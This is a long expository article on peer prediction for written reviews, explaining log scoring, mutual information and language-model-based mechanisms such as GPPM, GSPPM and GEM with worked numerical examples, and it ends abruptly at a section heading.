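# Language models as predictors in peer prediction for written reviews

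## How a report can be scored when nobody knows the right answer

Peer prediction is a way to pay people for honest, careful reports when nobody can check them against a correct answer. The organizer collects two reports on the same item and scores one by how well it predicts the other. Researchers developed the method in the early 2000s for ratings of products, papers and proposals, and for most of its history it worked only for short answers, such as yes or no, or one to five stars. Since 2024, researchers have been trying it on written reviews, using a language model (a program trained to predict text) to make the predictions.

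An example from academic reviewing shows what the method is for. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes two reviews of one paper, a 2020 submission to the machine learning conference ICLR. The human reviewer leaned towards rejection, arguing that a known textbook exercise already shows how to learn the functions the paper studies, and could not see the idea carrying over to problems where less is known in advance. The other review, by GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, praises the theory, calls the paper's focus on a small network both a strength and a weakness, and recommends more complex architectures and broader experiments, advice that would fit many papers at any such conference. An editor would like to pay more for the human's review, but can no longer tell the two apart by length and grammar and may not know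 enough to judge the substance.

Asking somebody else to grade the reviews only moves the problem to the grader, who also needs a reason to read carefully. The technology news site Slashdot, for example, had users rate other users' ratings. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005), the founding paper of peer prediction, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser add that the effort of grading the graders could have gone into more reviews.

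Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other can reward false reports. In an example from Miller and colleagues, half of all products are high quality. A high-quality product pleases 85% of raters and a low-quality one 45%. A rater who had a bad experience can work out that the next rater still has a 54% chance of having had a good one. If the editor pays her for matching the next rater's report, she will falsely report a good experience.

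### Paying for the prediction

The standard model distinguishes a reviewer's signal, which is what she learned about the paper, from her report, which is what she writes down. The two can differ because she is lazy, or kind, or knows the authors. In the model, two reviewers' signals are related because both read the same paper, but are otherwise independent.

How much a reviewer learns depends on her effort. Lu and colleagues use three levels. With no effort, she learns nothing. With low effort, she gets part of the full signal, such as an opinion of the writing from looking at the introduction. With high effort, she also forms a view on whether the idea is new and the method sound.

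The aim is to make careful reading and honest reporting a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. This means that when the others read carefully and report honestly, no reviewer can raise her expected payoff by doing otherwise, given what she believes about their signals. In an approximate equilibrium, she can gain at most a small amount, usually written ε.

In Miller and colleagues' method, the editor picks a second reviewer, the peer, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible peer report is given the first reviewer's report. The editor then looks at what the peer wrote and pays the first reviewer the logarithm of the probability calculated for it. This payment, called the log score, is zero if that probability was one and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The first reviewer only has to submit her report, because the editor does the calculation.

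The log score is a proper scoring rule, so honest probabilities maximise its expected value. Suppose a rater believes that the peer will write "good" with probability p, and the editor's forecast is q. Her expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q = p. She therefore wants the editor's forecast to match her own belief, and an honest report makes it match. The argument works only if different signals imply different beliefs about the peer. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance and show that it holds except by coincidence. The rater with the bad experience now expects a score of about −0.69 if she admits to it and about −0.75 if she hides it, even though she still thinks the peer will probably disagree with her.

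Miller and colleagues compare the log score with two other proper rules, the quadratic and the spherical, and find no clear winner, except that the log score behaves badly when probabilities get very small. The log score uses only the probability of the report that the peer actually wrote. This mattered little for star ratings, but it matters a great deal for text, because the quadratic and spherical rules also need the probabilities of all the other reports the peer might have written, and nobody can add those up over every possible review.

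### The mechanism in numbers

In the simplest case, a paper is good or bad with equal probability, and each reviewer independently perceives its quality correctly 80% of the time. Two reviewers therefore perceive the same quality with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The peer always reports honestly. If the other reviewer reports "good", the editor forecasts that the peer will report "good" with probability 0.68 and "bad" with probability 0.32. If she reports "bad", these probabilities are reversed. If she submits nothing, or a report too vague to change the forecast, both probabilities stay at 0.5.

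| What the reviewer does | Expected log score | Compared with a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the paper and reports honestly | −0.627 | +0.066 |
| Hands in an uninformative report | −0.693 | 0 |
| Writes "good" without reading | −0.763 | −0.069 |
| Reads the paper and reports the opposite | −0.898 | −0.205 |

An honest report has an expected score of 0.68 × ln 0.68 + 0.32 × ln 0.32, and a dishonest one has an expected score of 0.68 × ln 0.32 + 0.32 × ln 0.68. Bluffing scores lower than submitting a blank report because the editor's forecast changes as much after a bluff as after a report based on a real reading.

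The scores are in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and the editor has to convert them into money. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant doesn't change the incentive for honesty, so the editor can scale them up until the reward for reading covers the reviewer's effort. If reading the paper costs the reviewer the equivalent of $10, the scale has to be about $151 per nat, because the 0.066 nats gained by reading must be worth $10. Adding a constant doesn't change the incentive either, and the editor needs to add one because log scores are never positive. With $172 added, nobody ever owes money. The honest reviewer then expects about $77 and the reviewer who hands in a blank about $67, so most of the budget goes to guaranteeing that nobody loses money and a small part rewards reading.

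Miller and colleagues claim only that honesty is an equilibrium, and there may be others. Two reviewers who agree to always write "good" score −0.386 each, which is better than honest reviewers do. The guarantee is also about expected scores. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that a student grader who cares about a letter grade, or a worker whose bonus starts at a threshold, does not maximise an expected score, so truth-telling may stop being the best strategy for them. For people who dislike risk, Miller and colleagues suggest scoring a reviewer against several peers and averaging. This removes some of the luck, but not the risk that comes from the paper being reviewed.

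### Mutual information

The 0.066 in the table has a name. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. For two reviewers' signals X and Y it is the sum, over all pairs of values, of

P(x, y) × ln [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ].

The mutual information is zero when the signals are independent and positive otherwise. The logarithm for one particular pair is the pointwise mutual information, which is easier to read as ln P(y given x) − ln P(y). This is the log probability of the peer's report once the editor has seen the reviewer's report, minus its log probability beforehand. In the example, it is ln(0.68/0.5) = +0.307 when the two reviewers agree and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.446 when they disagree. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is the mutual information, 0.68 × 0.307 − 0.32 × 0.446 = 0.066.

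An honest reviewer who submits report x earns ln P(y given x), where y is the other reviewer's report, and a blank report earns ln P(y). The average difference between these scores is, by definition, the mutual information between the two reports. So an editor who pays the difference for each report pays, on average, for exactly the information that one report carries about the other.

The data processing inequality makes mutual information useful for incentives. By this theorem, a reviewer who alters her report using only her own signal, whether by lying, blurring, rounding or randomizing, cannot increase its mutual information with the peer's report. Suppose a reviewer dislikes giving bad news and reports half of her "bad" impressions as "good". Her reports then carry 0.022 nats of information about the peer's, a third of what honest reports would carry. The editor's rule lowers her score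 further because its forecast assumes honest reports, so her inflated "good" moves the forecast too far. Her expected score is −0.695, slightly below that of a blank report.

Honest reporting may not be a reviewer's best strategy if she knows something beyond her own signal. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who also has some idea of how computer scientists will judge a proposal. If the form asks only for her own opinion, she may do better by shifting it towards theirs, because that brings the editor's forecast closer to what she expects. They propose asking for every dimension that could help predict the peer's review, so that she keeps no useful information private.

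### What the editor has to know beforehand

All of this relied on the editor knowing that half the papers are good and that reviewers are right 80% of the time. Those two facts determine the prior, which is the joint distribution of what different reviewers will say about a paper. The editor needs the prior to calculate the 0.68.

A wrong prior can make lying score better than honesty. Suppose nine papers in ten are good and the reviewers know this, but the editor assumes an even split. A reviewer who perceives a bad paper correctly believes that her peer will write "good" with probability 0.62, since her own impression is quite likely a mistake. If she honestly reports "bad", the editor forecasts "good" with probability 0.32. If she falsely reports "good", the forecast is 0.68, which is much nearer to her belief. Her expected score is therefore −0.85 if she is honest and −0.68 if she lies.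 With the correct prior, honesty scores higher, at −0.67 compared with −0.74 for lying.

For ratings, the editor can estimate the prior from past data. Miller and colleagues describe a site that sorts its products into nine types by their share of favourable ratings, from 10% to 90%. The site counts how common each type is and uses those counts as the prior, which it updates with each new rating. In their example, one favourable rating raises the chance of another from 0.50 to 0.59. This works because the same few ratings recur often. Written reviews hardly ever repeat, so the editor can't estimate a prior by counting them.

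Researchers have found two ways to score reports without a known prior, and both have the same problem with text. One is to give the reviewers many similar items. Arpita Ghosh and Anirban Dasgupta introduced this multi-task setting in 2013 for yes-or-no answers, and a later mechanism, Correlated Agreement, extends it to answers with more options. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, Correlated Agreement uses a bonus question and a penalty question. A reviewer gains a point if her answer to the bonus question agrees with her peer's answer to the same question, and loses a point if it agrees with her peer's answer to the penalty question. In the running example, honest reviewers agree on the same paper 68% of the time and on different papers 50%, so they average 0.18 points. Someone who always writes "good" agrees equally often on both and averages zero.

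The other way is to ask people for the missing numbers. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer, for instance that 70% will write "good". The score rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, so the group's predictions take the place of the prior. On a good paper in the running example, 80% of reviewers write "good", but their predictions for "good" average only 61%, because the reviewers who misjudged the paper expect others to have misjudged it too. MIT's project page, *Bayesian truth serum*, lists applications including artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting.

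A reviewer can say that 70% of her colleagues will like a paper, but she cannot write down a probability for every written review they might produce. Lu and colleagues note a similar problem with the multi-task approach, where the space of possible reports is far too big for anyone to learn its structure from the reports themselves.

### How many report pairs it takes

In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (August 2026), Aznag, Bowers and colleagues studied how many pairs of reports an editor needs to make each reviewer's average payment equal a measure of mutual information, if the editor knows nothing about the prior. They count as mutual information any measure that obeys the data processing inequality and is zero for independent reports. With three or fewer pairs, the only payment that meets this goal is one that always averages zero.

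For yes-or-no reports, the chance of any particular run of k pairs is a product of k joint probabilities, so the average payment must be a polynomial of degree at most k in those probabilities. The average payment must be zero whenever the reports are independent, which happens when the determinant of the two-by-two table of joint probabilities is zero, so the determinant divides the polynomial. Because the average payment can also never be negative, it must touch zero without crossing it, so the determinant must be a factor twice. The squared determinant has degree four, so k must be at least four.

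With four or five pairs, the only solution for yes-or-no reports, up to scale, is the squared determinant, a measure that Yuqing Kong had proposed earlier. For four pairs, the rule pays 8/3 if each reviewer says "yes" to two items and "no" to two, and they either agree on all four or disagree on all four. It charges 4/3 if each of the four possible combinations of reports appears once, and otherwise pays nothing. In the running example, honest reports earn 0.13 on average.

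The number of shared items required grows with the number of possible reports. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proved that when both reviewers choose among n possible reports, 2n shared items are necessary and sufficient. A five-star scale therefore requires ten. Even if there were only a thousand possible written reviews, far fewer than there really are, the same two reviewers would both have to read two thousand papers.

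Aznag and colleagues get under the limit by letting the number of pairs vary. A payment based on the quadratic score then needs only three pairs on average, whatever the number of options. This doesn't help with free text, because the rule pays zero unless the peer has written the identical report on two items. Patient reviewers can also increase their own pay by answering in a way that keeps the session going.

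Without the true joint distribution, no fixed number of pairs gives an exactly unbiased estimate of Shannon's mutual information, the 0.066 above. The log score in the worked example gave an unbiased estimate from a single pair because the true joint distribution was already known. An editor with two or three reviews of one paper has to get the distribution from another source.

### The probability of a whole text

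A language model is a candidate for that somewhere else, because assigning probabilities to text is what its makers train it to do. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it produces a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, each taken at the token that actually came:

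P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 given token 1) × P(token 3 given tokens 1 and 2) × …

To get the probability of a peer report given the report being scored, Lu and colleagues put the scored report into the model's prompt, with an instruction to act as the paper's other reviewer. They then feed in the peer report and add up the log probabilities of its tokens, which gives the log probability of the whole report. The model does not generate any text. This method requires access to token probabilities, which open models such as Llama 2 provide and many commercial services do not.

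The total log probability of a peer report depends heavily on its length, which the scored reviewer doesn't control. A peer report of 300 tokens with an average log probability of −1.2 per token has a total of −360, and a longer one would have a lower total still. Subtracting the log probability of the same peer report without the scored report in the prompt removes most of this effect and leaves the pointwise mutual information between the two reports. The subtraction doesn't change the scored reviewer's incentives, because nothing that reviewer writes can affect the subtracted term.

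In the earlier example of the submission with the textbook exercise, the peer report might contain the three-token phrase "known textbook result". With no other review in the prompt, the model might give those tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5 (all the probabilities here are invented), which multiply to 0.001. With the human's review in the prompt, including its objection, the probabilities might be 0.05, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.015. The phrase is now fifteen times as likely, so the human reviewer scores ln 15, or about 2.7 nats, for those three tokens. With GPT-4's call for broader experiments in the prompt instead, the probabilities would be about the same as with no review, so GPT-4 would score about zero for the phrase.

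## Using a language model's probabilities in place of the missing prior

An editor who knew the true joint distribution of two reviews could run Miller and colleagues' mechanism on free text without changing anything else. Lu and colleagues propose taking that distribution from a language model. There is good reason to expect this to work, because developers train such a model on a vast amount of human writing to raise the log probability of each token that actually came next. That quantity is the log score, so training already favours the honest forecasts the editor needs. The writing includes reviews, replies to reviews and arguments over the same book or restaurant, so a model with one review in its prompt can assign sensible probabilities to a second. The editor then needs only one paper and two reviews, without similar papers or forecasts from the reviewers.

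Lu and colleagues argue that language models may make text easier to score than ratings. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper four stars out of five. Whether the next reviewer will also give four depends on how generous the reviewers are and how often they agree. The editor can't learn either from the number four, so they must again estimate a prior from old ratings. The sentence "the main result is a known textbook exercise" contains more context. It makes a second expert's doubts about novelty more likely at almost any conference, and a language model can estimate by how much. Lu and colleagues add that ratings on online platforms have inflated so much that they hardly separate good from bad, while the text of reviews has stayed more stable.

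The claim looks weaker if the simpler report is a ranking. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) score a reviewer by how closely her ranking of several papers agrees, pair by pair, with a randomly drawn peer's. If she ranks three papers A, B, C and the peer ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so she scores (2 − 1)/3, or a third. For a broad class of models of noisy rankings, Chen and colleagues prove that when the peer is honest, an honest ranking is at least as likely as any other to reach any given score. This guarantee covers reviewers who dislike risk or care about a cutoff, whom the log score doesn't cover, and it doesn't require a language model. But a ranking doesn't give paper C's authors the reasons it came last, so an editor who wants those reasons has to collect text.

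### GPPM and GSPPM

Write P for the true probabilities and Q for the language model's. The Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism, or GPPM, scores a reviewer by

ln Q(peer report given her report).

The Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism, or GSPPM, also puts a public summary of the item into the model's prompt, such as the paper's abstract, and scores her by

ln Q(peer report given her report and the synopsis).

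Both scores are Miller and colleagues' log score with Q in place of P. As before, the editor converts them into money by multiplying by one constant and adding another.

Lu and colleagues' model distinguishes between no effort, low effort and high effort. The low-effort signal is a function of the high-effort signal, so a reviewer who reads the whole paper also has whatever information she would have got from the introduction alone. The model therefore excludes cases where a skimmer notices something that a careful reader misses. It assigns a higher cost to high effort than to low effort, and zero cost to no effort.

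The theory also needs an assumption about how good the language model is. It uses the KL divergence, which compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P, Q) = the sum over all y of P(y) × ln [ P(y) / Q(y) ].

This divergence is the expected log score that an editor loses by forecasting with Q when the truth is P, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Lu and colleagues assume that, for some prompt, the divergence between P(y given x) and Q(y given x) is at most ε for every signal x that a careful reviewer might have, and that all the reviewers know this. For GSPPM they make the same assumption with P and Q both also conditioned on the synopsis, and call the bound ε′. They describe the assumption as strong.

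### Why a lie gains at most ε

Take a reviewer who has read the paper carefully and has signal x, and suppose that the peer has read it carefully too and will report honestly. If she reports x, her expected score is

sum over y of P(y given x) × ln Q(y given x) = −H(Y given x) − D ≥ −H(Y given x) − ε.

H is the entropy, the average negative log probability, which measures how uncertain she still is about the peer's report once she knows x. D is the divergence between the true distribution and the model's.

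Suppose she hands in some other text r instead. The model turns r into some forecast, good or bad. Because the log score is proper, no forecast has a higher expected score than her own belief:

sum over y of P(y given x) × ln Q(y given r) ≤ sum over y of P(y given x) × ln P(y given x) = −H(Y given x).

Whatever a reviewer writes, her expected score is at most −H(Y given x). An honest review has an expected score within ε of that limit, so lying can raise her expected score by at most ε.

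The bound is nearly tight in an earlier example, where an editor assumed an even split of good and bad papers when nine in ten were good, and a reviewer with a bad impression did better by lying. The divergence between the correct forecast and the editor's was 0.18 nats, and the lie gained her 0.17. An editor therefore can't count on reviewers gaining much less than the theorem allows.

The same cap applies to reviewers who read less. Whatever a skimmer writes, her expected score is at most −H(Y given her skim), and a reviewer who read nothing can expect at most −H(Y). A careful reading always leaves at most as much uncertainty as a skim. (The published proof prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the next line uses it correctly.) Subtracting gives the lead that a careful, honest reviewer is sure of:

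- over a skimmer, at least I(X; Y given the skim) − ε
- over a reviewer who read nothing, at least I(X; Y) − ε.

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between the two careful signals. I(X; Y given the skim) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much a careful reading adds about the peer's report beyond what the skim gave. For GSPPM, both are also conditional on the synopsis, and ε′ replaces ε.

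The proof requires the model to be accurate only when it forecasts from an honest and careful report. If the prompt contains a bluff or a shallow review, the forecast can be badly wrong without raising the expected score above the cap, so the editor doesn't have to foresee every trick. The cap holds only if Q is a probability distribution, meaning that the probabilities of all possible peer reports sum to one. Token probabilities meet this condition by construction, but one of Lu and colleagues' implementations, described below, does not.

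### Paying enough for a careful reading

A lead in nats only matters if it is worth more than the effort. Suppose a careful reading costs the reviewer the equivalent of $10 and a skim costs $2. Suppose also that a careful reading carries 5 nats of information about the peer's report, and that a skim would have supplied 3 of them. The 2 nats that careful reading adds to skimming have to cover the extra $8, which takes $4 per nat. All 5 nats together have to cover $10, which takes only $2 per nat. The editor needs the larger of the two, $4. In general the scale is

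α = the larger of (c_high − c_low) / I(X; Y given the skim) and c_high / I(X; Y),

where c_high and c_low are the costs of the two levels of effort. Lu and colleagues prove that with this scale, careful reading and honest reporting form an approximate equilibrium in which no reviewer can gain more than α × ε by doing anything else. If ε is half a nat, that is $2.

The earlier example with good and bad papers needed a payment of about $151 per nat, because a one-word verdict carries only 0.066 nats about another. A written review can carry far more, so the payment per nat can be much smaller. But the error ε also grows with length. In the example, once ε reaches 2 nats, the reviewer's possible gain is $8, which equals the extra cost of reading carefully, and the theorem no longer rules out that skimming pays better. An average error of 0.01 nats per token would already add up to 3 nats over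 a peer report of 300 tokens.

### What the synopsis takes away

GPPM gives fairly high scores to reviewers who only skim the paper. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a shallow review shows only that the paper proposes a new machine learning algorithm. This makes "loss function" and "training" more likely to appear in the peer's review, which raises the shallow reviewer's score even though she has told the editor nothing that wasn't in the abstract. If the prompt includes the abstract from the start, those words are already likely, and repeating what it says doesn't raise her score.

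The same invented figures show the effect on pay. Suppose the abstract contains everything a skimmer would learn and the predictor is perfect. Under GSPPM, a careful reading is then worth 2 nats more than a blank, and a skim is worth no more than a blank. The scale has to rise to $5 per nat for 2 nats to cover the full $10.

| | GPPM score above a blank | Pay at $4 per nat | Left after effort | GSPPM score above a blank | Pay at $5 per nat | Left after effort |
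|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 5 nats | $20 | $10 | 2 nats | $10 | $0 |
| Skims | 3 nats | $12 | $10 | 0 | $0 | −$2 |
| Reads nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The ties in the table come from using the smallest scale that works, and a real editor would set it slightly higher. Under GPPM, the editor has to pay a careful reviewer $20 for $10 of work, because she must come out as well as a skimmer who collects $12 for $2 of work. GSPPM gets the same careful reading for $10. But GSPPM's scale is higher, so the same error has a larger effect on payments. With half a nat of error, a dishonest reviewer could gain up to $2.50, compared with $2 under GPPM.

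Lu and colleagues prove a general version for the case where the synopsis determines everything a skimmer learns and reveals no more about a careful reader's signal than the skim does. In that case, a careful reviewer's guaranteed lead over a skimmer is the same in both mechanisms, but under GSPPM her guaranteed lead over someone who read nothing shrinks to equal her lead over the skimmer. They also expect GSPPM scores to be less noisy, since the parts of a review that anyone could write no longer affect the scores.

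When the synopsis is just the abstract, a reviewer can learn more by glancing at the results section, and a language model can learn more from the full paper in its prompt. GSPPM still rewards any of this extra information that helps predict the peer's review. An editor could put more into the synopsis, up to a machine-written review of the paper, so that reviewers are rewarded only for what they add to it. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) does something similar for crowd workers who pass off a model's answers as their own. It extends Correlated Agreement, the rule with a bonus question and a penalty question, to score answers conditional on an outside source of information. The method also drops the assumption that more effort always gives a strictly better signal.

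### Token-Raw and Token-Preprocess

Lu and colleagues describe three ways to get the model's prediction. Token-Raw applies the calculation already shown for the phrase "known textbook result" to both reviews exactly as written.

The difficulty is that two raw reviews of the same paper have a lot in common besides their opinions. Most reviewers begin by summarising the paper, so any review with a summary helps predict the next reviewer's opening paragraph. Vocabulary, sentence structure and even grammatical errors also affect the probabilities. Lu and colleagues call these shortcuts, a machine learning term for patterns that accompany the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. A machine-written review has an excellent summary, so it can earn a reward for that summary even if its judgments are worthless.

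Token-Preprocess removes the shortcuts before scoring. A language model first rewrites both reviews in a fixed format, as judgments in a standard style, and leaves out material such as the summary. The editor then applies Token-Raw to the rewritten versions. The same model has to rewrite every review, but a different one can supply the probabilities. The two reviews of the 2020 ICLR submission might come out like this:

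- Human: "The result is not significant, because methods for learning these functions already exist. The approach may not extend to problems where less is known in advance."
- GPT-4: "The theory is a valuable contribution. The experiments are too narrow. The focus on a small network limits practical relevance."

Token-Preprocess removes GPT-4's polish and leaves what each review claims about the paper. On ICLR papers, GPPM distinguished GPT-4's reviews from human ones with Token-Preprocess but not with Token-Raw. Token-Raw was more sensitive when Lu and colleagues swapped in a review of a different paper or deleted sentences. They suspect that the summary the reviews share explains both results, because it makes a review of the wrong paper easy to detect and helps GPT-4's fluent reviews score well.

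How much the rewriting should keep depends on the task, and Lu and colleagues say that the editor has to balance detail against distillation. The choice also affects the guarantee, because if the rewriting drops a remark that would have helped to predict the peer's report, the model's forecast falls short of the honest reviewer's belief, and the shortfall counts towards ε. A reviewer who has learned what the rewriting tends to drop also has a reason to write for the rewriting model instead of the paper's authors.

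Both versions of Token need a model whose probabilities the editor can read, which in 2024 meant open models such as Llama 2 and ChatGLM. Lu and colleagues designed a third implementation for closed models such as GPT-4.

### Judgment

The Judgment method uses the model as a black box. The model breaks the peer's review into separate judgments, and the editor asks it how strongly the scored review supports or contradicts each one, on a scale from −3 to 3. Lu and colleagues treat the rating as the gain in the judgment's log probability. In the example below, each point doubles the likelihood ratio, so a rating of 3 means the judgment is eight times as likely as it would be without the scored review, 0 means the review makes no difference, and −3 means the judgment is an eighth as likely. The reviewer's score is the sum of the ratings.

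Suppose a second human had reviewed the ICLR submission and made three judgments. The ratings are invented, but they are based on the two reviews.

| The peer's judgment | Rated against the human's review | Rated against GPT-4's review |
|---|---|---|
| The result adds little, because methods for learning these functions already exist | +3 | −2 |
| The idea may not carry over to harder problems | +2 | +1 |
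| The experiments are too small | 0 | +2 |
| Total | +5 | +1 |
| Peer report becomes likelier by a factor of | 32 | 2 |

The human's review makes the same criticism as the peer's and gains three points. GPT-4's review loses two points for praising the theory, which suggests the opposite judgment. Its call for more complex architectures weakly supports the peer's second judgment, and its complaint about the experiments matches the third. One point is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the human's review scores about 3.5 nats in total and GPT-4's about 0.7.

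The third row contains a mistake that is easy to make with this scale. A rating of +2 means four times as likely, and a probability can't exceed one, so no judgment that appears in more than a quarter of reviews can deserve it. Reviewers often ask for more experiments, and if half of them do, the correct rating is at most +1, however closely the two reviews agree. A model that rates how well two statements match but ignores how common the statement is will over-reward the generic complaints that fill lazy or machine-written reviews.

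Judgment also takes a shortcut by adding up the ratings. This treats the peer's judgments as independent of each other given the scored review, but real judgments overlap. Suppose the peer had also written that the paper lacks novelty, which mostly repeats the first judgment. The human might gain another three points, and the peer report would then count as 256 times as likely instead of 32 times. Token avoids this double counting because each token's probability is conditioned on the earlier part of the peer's review.

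The other shortcut is to ignore the judgments that the peer did not make. If judgments are independent, the probability of a whole report is a product with one factor for every judgment in it and one for every possible judgment missing from it. Nobody can list all the possible judgments about a new paper, so Lu and colleagues leave out the factors for the missing ones. As a result, the proof that a lie gains at most ε doesn't cover their implementation. Take a single judgment that the peer will make with probability p, and let q be the forecast. With both factors, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = p. Without the factor for a missing judgment, it is p ln q, which keeps rising until q reaches one. A reviewer then gains from any sentence that makes more of the peer's possible judgments look likely, whether or not she believes it, and her only risk is contradicting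 something that the peer does say.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Judgment is not an accurate estimate of the probability in general, but defend it because an editor can run it on a closed model. They also offer a variant that clusters the judgments in past reviews and estimates the distribution from the clusters. Unlike the other versions, this one requires historical data, but a finite list of clusters would let the editor restore the missing factors.

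### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Access to probabilities is still a practical problem. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) cites model providers' inconsistent support for them as a reason to score with a plain question that any provider's model can answer.

*PromptNCE* (2026) is the later method most similar to Judgment. It estimates pointwise mutual information from prompts alone, and tests the estimates on three public datasets whose true values come from human data. One version asks the model for the value directly. Another has the model spread probability over a set of candidate texts, plus an option called OTHER for everything outside the set. Unlike Judgment's ratings, these probabilities must add up to a fixed total, so raising one lowers the others.

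*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats all these methods as settings of one design. The designer chooses a measure of information, a way to estimate it, a way to make predictions, and a unit of text, which is tokens in one method and statements in Judgment. Across peer reviews, summaries and question answering, the best new combination used statements and was more reliable than GPPM. So splitting a review into judgments seems to have been sound, and the weak part of the 2024 version was probably how it turned the judgments into a number.

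Other projects apply these methods to language models themselves. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) reuses Token-Preprocess to compare models as reviewers, and *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the pointwise mutual information between models' answers to weight each answer in training.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, change the theory as well. Lu and colleagues assume one true distribution that every reviewer knows and one predictor within ε of it. People and models differ in what they expect others to say, so Qiu and colleagues let each participant and each predictor have a prior of its own, drawn from a common population. They prove that honesty is still an approximate equilibrium if there are enough of both. The number that suffices is

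16 × (I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln [ (I₀ + L₀)/ε + (number of possible answers)/δ ],

where I₀ limits how informative one answer can be about another, L₀ limits how far the priors can differ, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Even if the editor is very tolerant and sets ε equal to I₀ + L₀, with δ at 5%, four-option questions take about 70 participants and 70 predictors. For free text, Qiu and colleagues give the example of all strings shorter than 1,024 ASCII characters, and for those the formula asks for about 80,000 of each. The formula gives a number that is sufficient, and fewer may well do. Their own training experiment used four participants.

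## Scoring and training language models by how well their answers predict each other

An editor who pays reviewers only needs a score that makes honesty each reviewer's best choice, but ranking language models by how informative their reviews are requires comparing scores across different papers and peers. GPPM's score suits this poorly because it mostly reflects the length of the peer's review. Xu and colleagues adapt the score for comparing models in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, and Qiu and colleagues then train models with a very similar score.

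### GEM

GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, scores a model's review x against a peer report y on the same paper by

ln Q(y given x) − ln Q(y).

This is the predictor's estimate of the two texts' pointwise mutual information, and a model's overall score is the average over many papers.

In an invented example, review A is scored against a long peer report, whose log probability is −360 before the predictor sees A and −340 after. Review B is scored against a short peer report, whose log probability rises from −120 to −115 when the predictor sees B. GPPM scores B far higher, at −115 against −340. GEM scores A higher, at 20 against 5, because seeing A improves the prediction of its peer report more.

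The subtraction doesn't affect incentives, and it doesn't change the models' ranking if they all review the same papers and are scored against the same peers, because it shifts every average by the same amount. It does matter for comparing individual reviews, and it sets the score to zero for a review that gives the predictor no information.

GEM keeps the rewriting step from Token-Preprocess. GPT-4o turns both reviews into lines that begin "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests", with instructions to leave out the paper's topic, ideas, methods and findings. This can remove the detail that separates informed criticism from careless criticism. The objection that a paper's main result is a known textbook exercise would become something like "The reviewer criticizes the lack of novelty", and so would a complaint about novelty from someone who hadn't read the proof.

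GEM-S adds a synopsis to the prompt in both terms:

ln Q(y given x and the synopsis) − ln Q(y given the synopsis).

In one version the synopsis is the abstract. The other adds a list of the strengths and weaknesses that the authors state, which GPT-4o extracts from the paper. When the synopsis is only the abstract, a model still gets some credit for finding limitations that the authors admit later in the paper. Adding the list leaves credit only for criticism that the authors didn't supply. GPT-4o's reviews average 20.1 under GEM, 7.6 given the abstract and 2.8 given both, which suggests that most of their GEM score comes from what the authors had already said about the paper.

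### When a noisier reviewer scores lower

Xu and colleagues prove that GEM ranks some pairs of models correctly even when the peer reports are imperfect. They use an ordering from the statistician David Blackwell, in which model H is more informative than model L if someone could produce L's reviews by adding noise to H's, without looking at the paper again. For example, a model that deletes every second judgment from H's reviews ranks below H. Many pairs can't be ordered this way. If one model is good at checking proofs and another at checking experiments, neither's reviews are a noisy copy of the other's, so the result doesn't apply to them.

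Where the order does apply, H's average GEM score is at least L's minus ε, if there are enough papers and the predictor's error is at most ε. The subtracted term is the same for both models, so it cancels, and the rest follows the earlier proof that lying gains at most ε. H's average log score is within ε of the best possible for its reviews, and by the data processing inequality, the best possible score for L's reviews is no higher.

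The printed condition on the predictor's error has its two distributions in the wrong order. Xu and colleagues bound D(Q, P), which averages over the texts that the language model would write, but the proof needs a bound on D(P, Q), which averages over the reports that peers write. The two can differ a lot. Suppose one peer in a hundred would raise an ethical objection to a paper, and the predictor gives this a probability of one in a million. Then D(Q, P) is 0.010 and D(P, Q) is 0.082. As the predictor's probability falls towards zero, D(Q, P) stays near 0.010, but D(P, Q) grows without limit, and so does the loss in H's expected score. If the predictor forecasts well from L's reviews, L can then beat H by far more than the printed ε. Swapping the two distributions repairs the proposition and gives the condition that Lu and colleagues assume for GPPM. The version for GEM-S needs the same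 correction.

The proposition covers only the order of the scores. Their size depends on the subtracted term too:

average GEM = I(X; Y) − (average divergence with the review in the prompt) + (divergence without it).

A predictor that poorly models what reviewers usually write therefore inflates every model's score. The same GPT-4o reviews average 20.1 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as predictor and 48.0 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Any review in the prompt, good or bad, probably shows the small model what a list of judgments tends to look like. Neither figure is a reliable measurement in nats.

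### Source, target and expert

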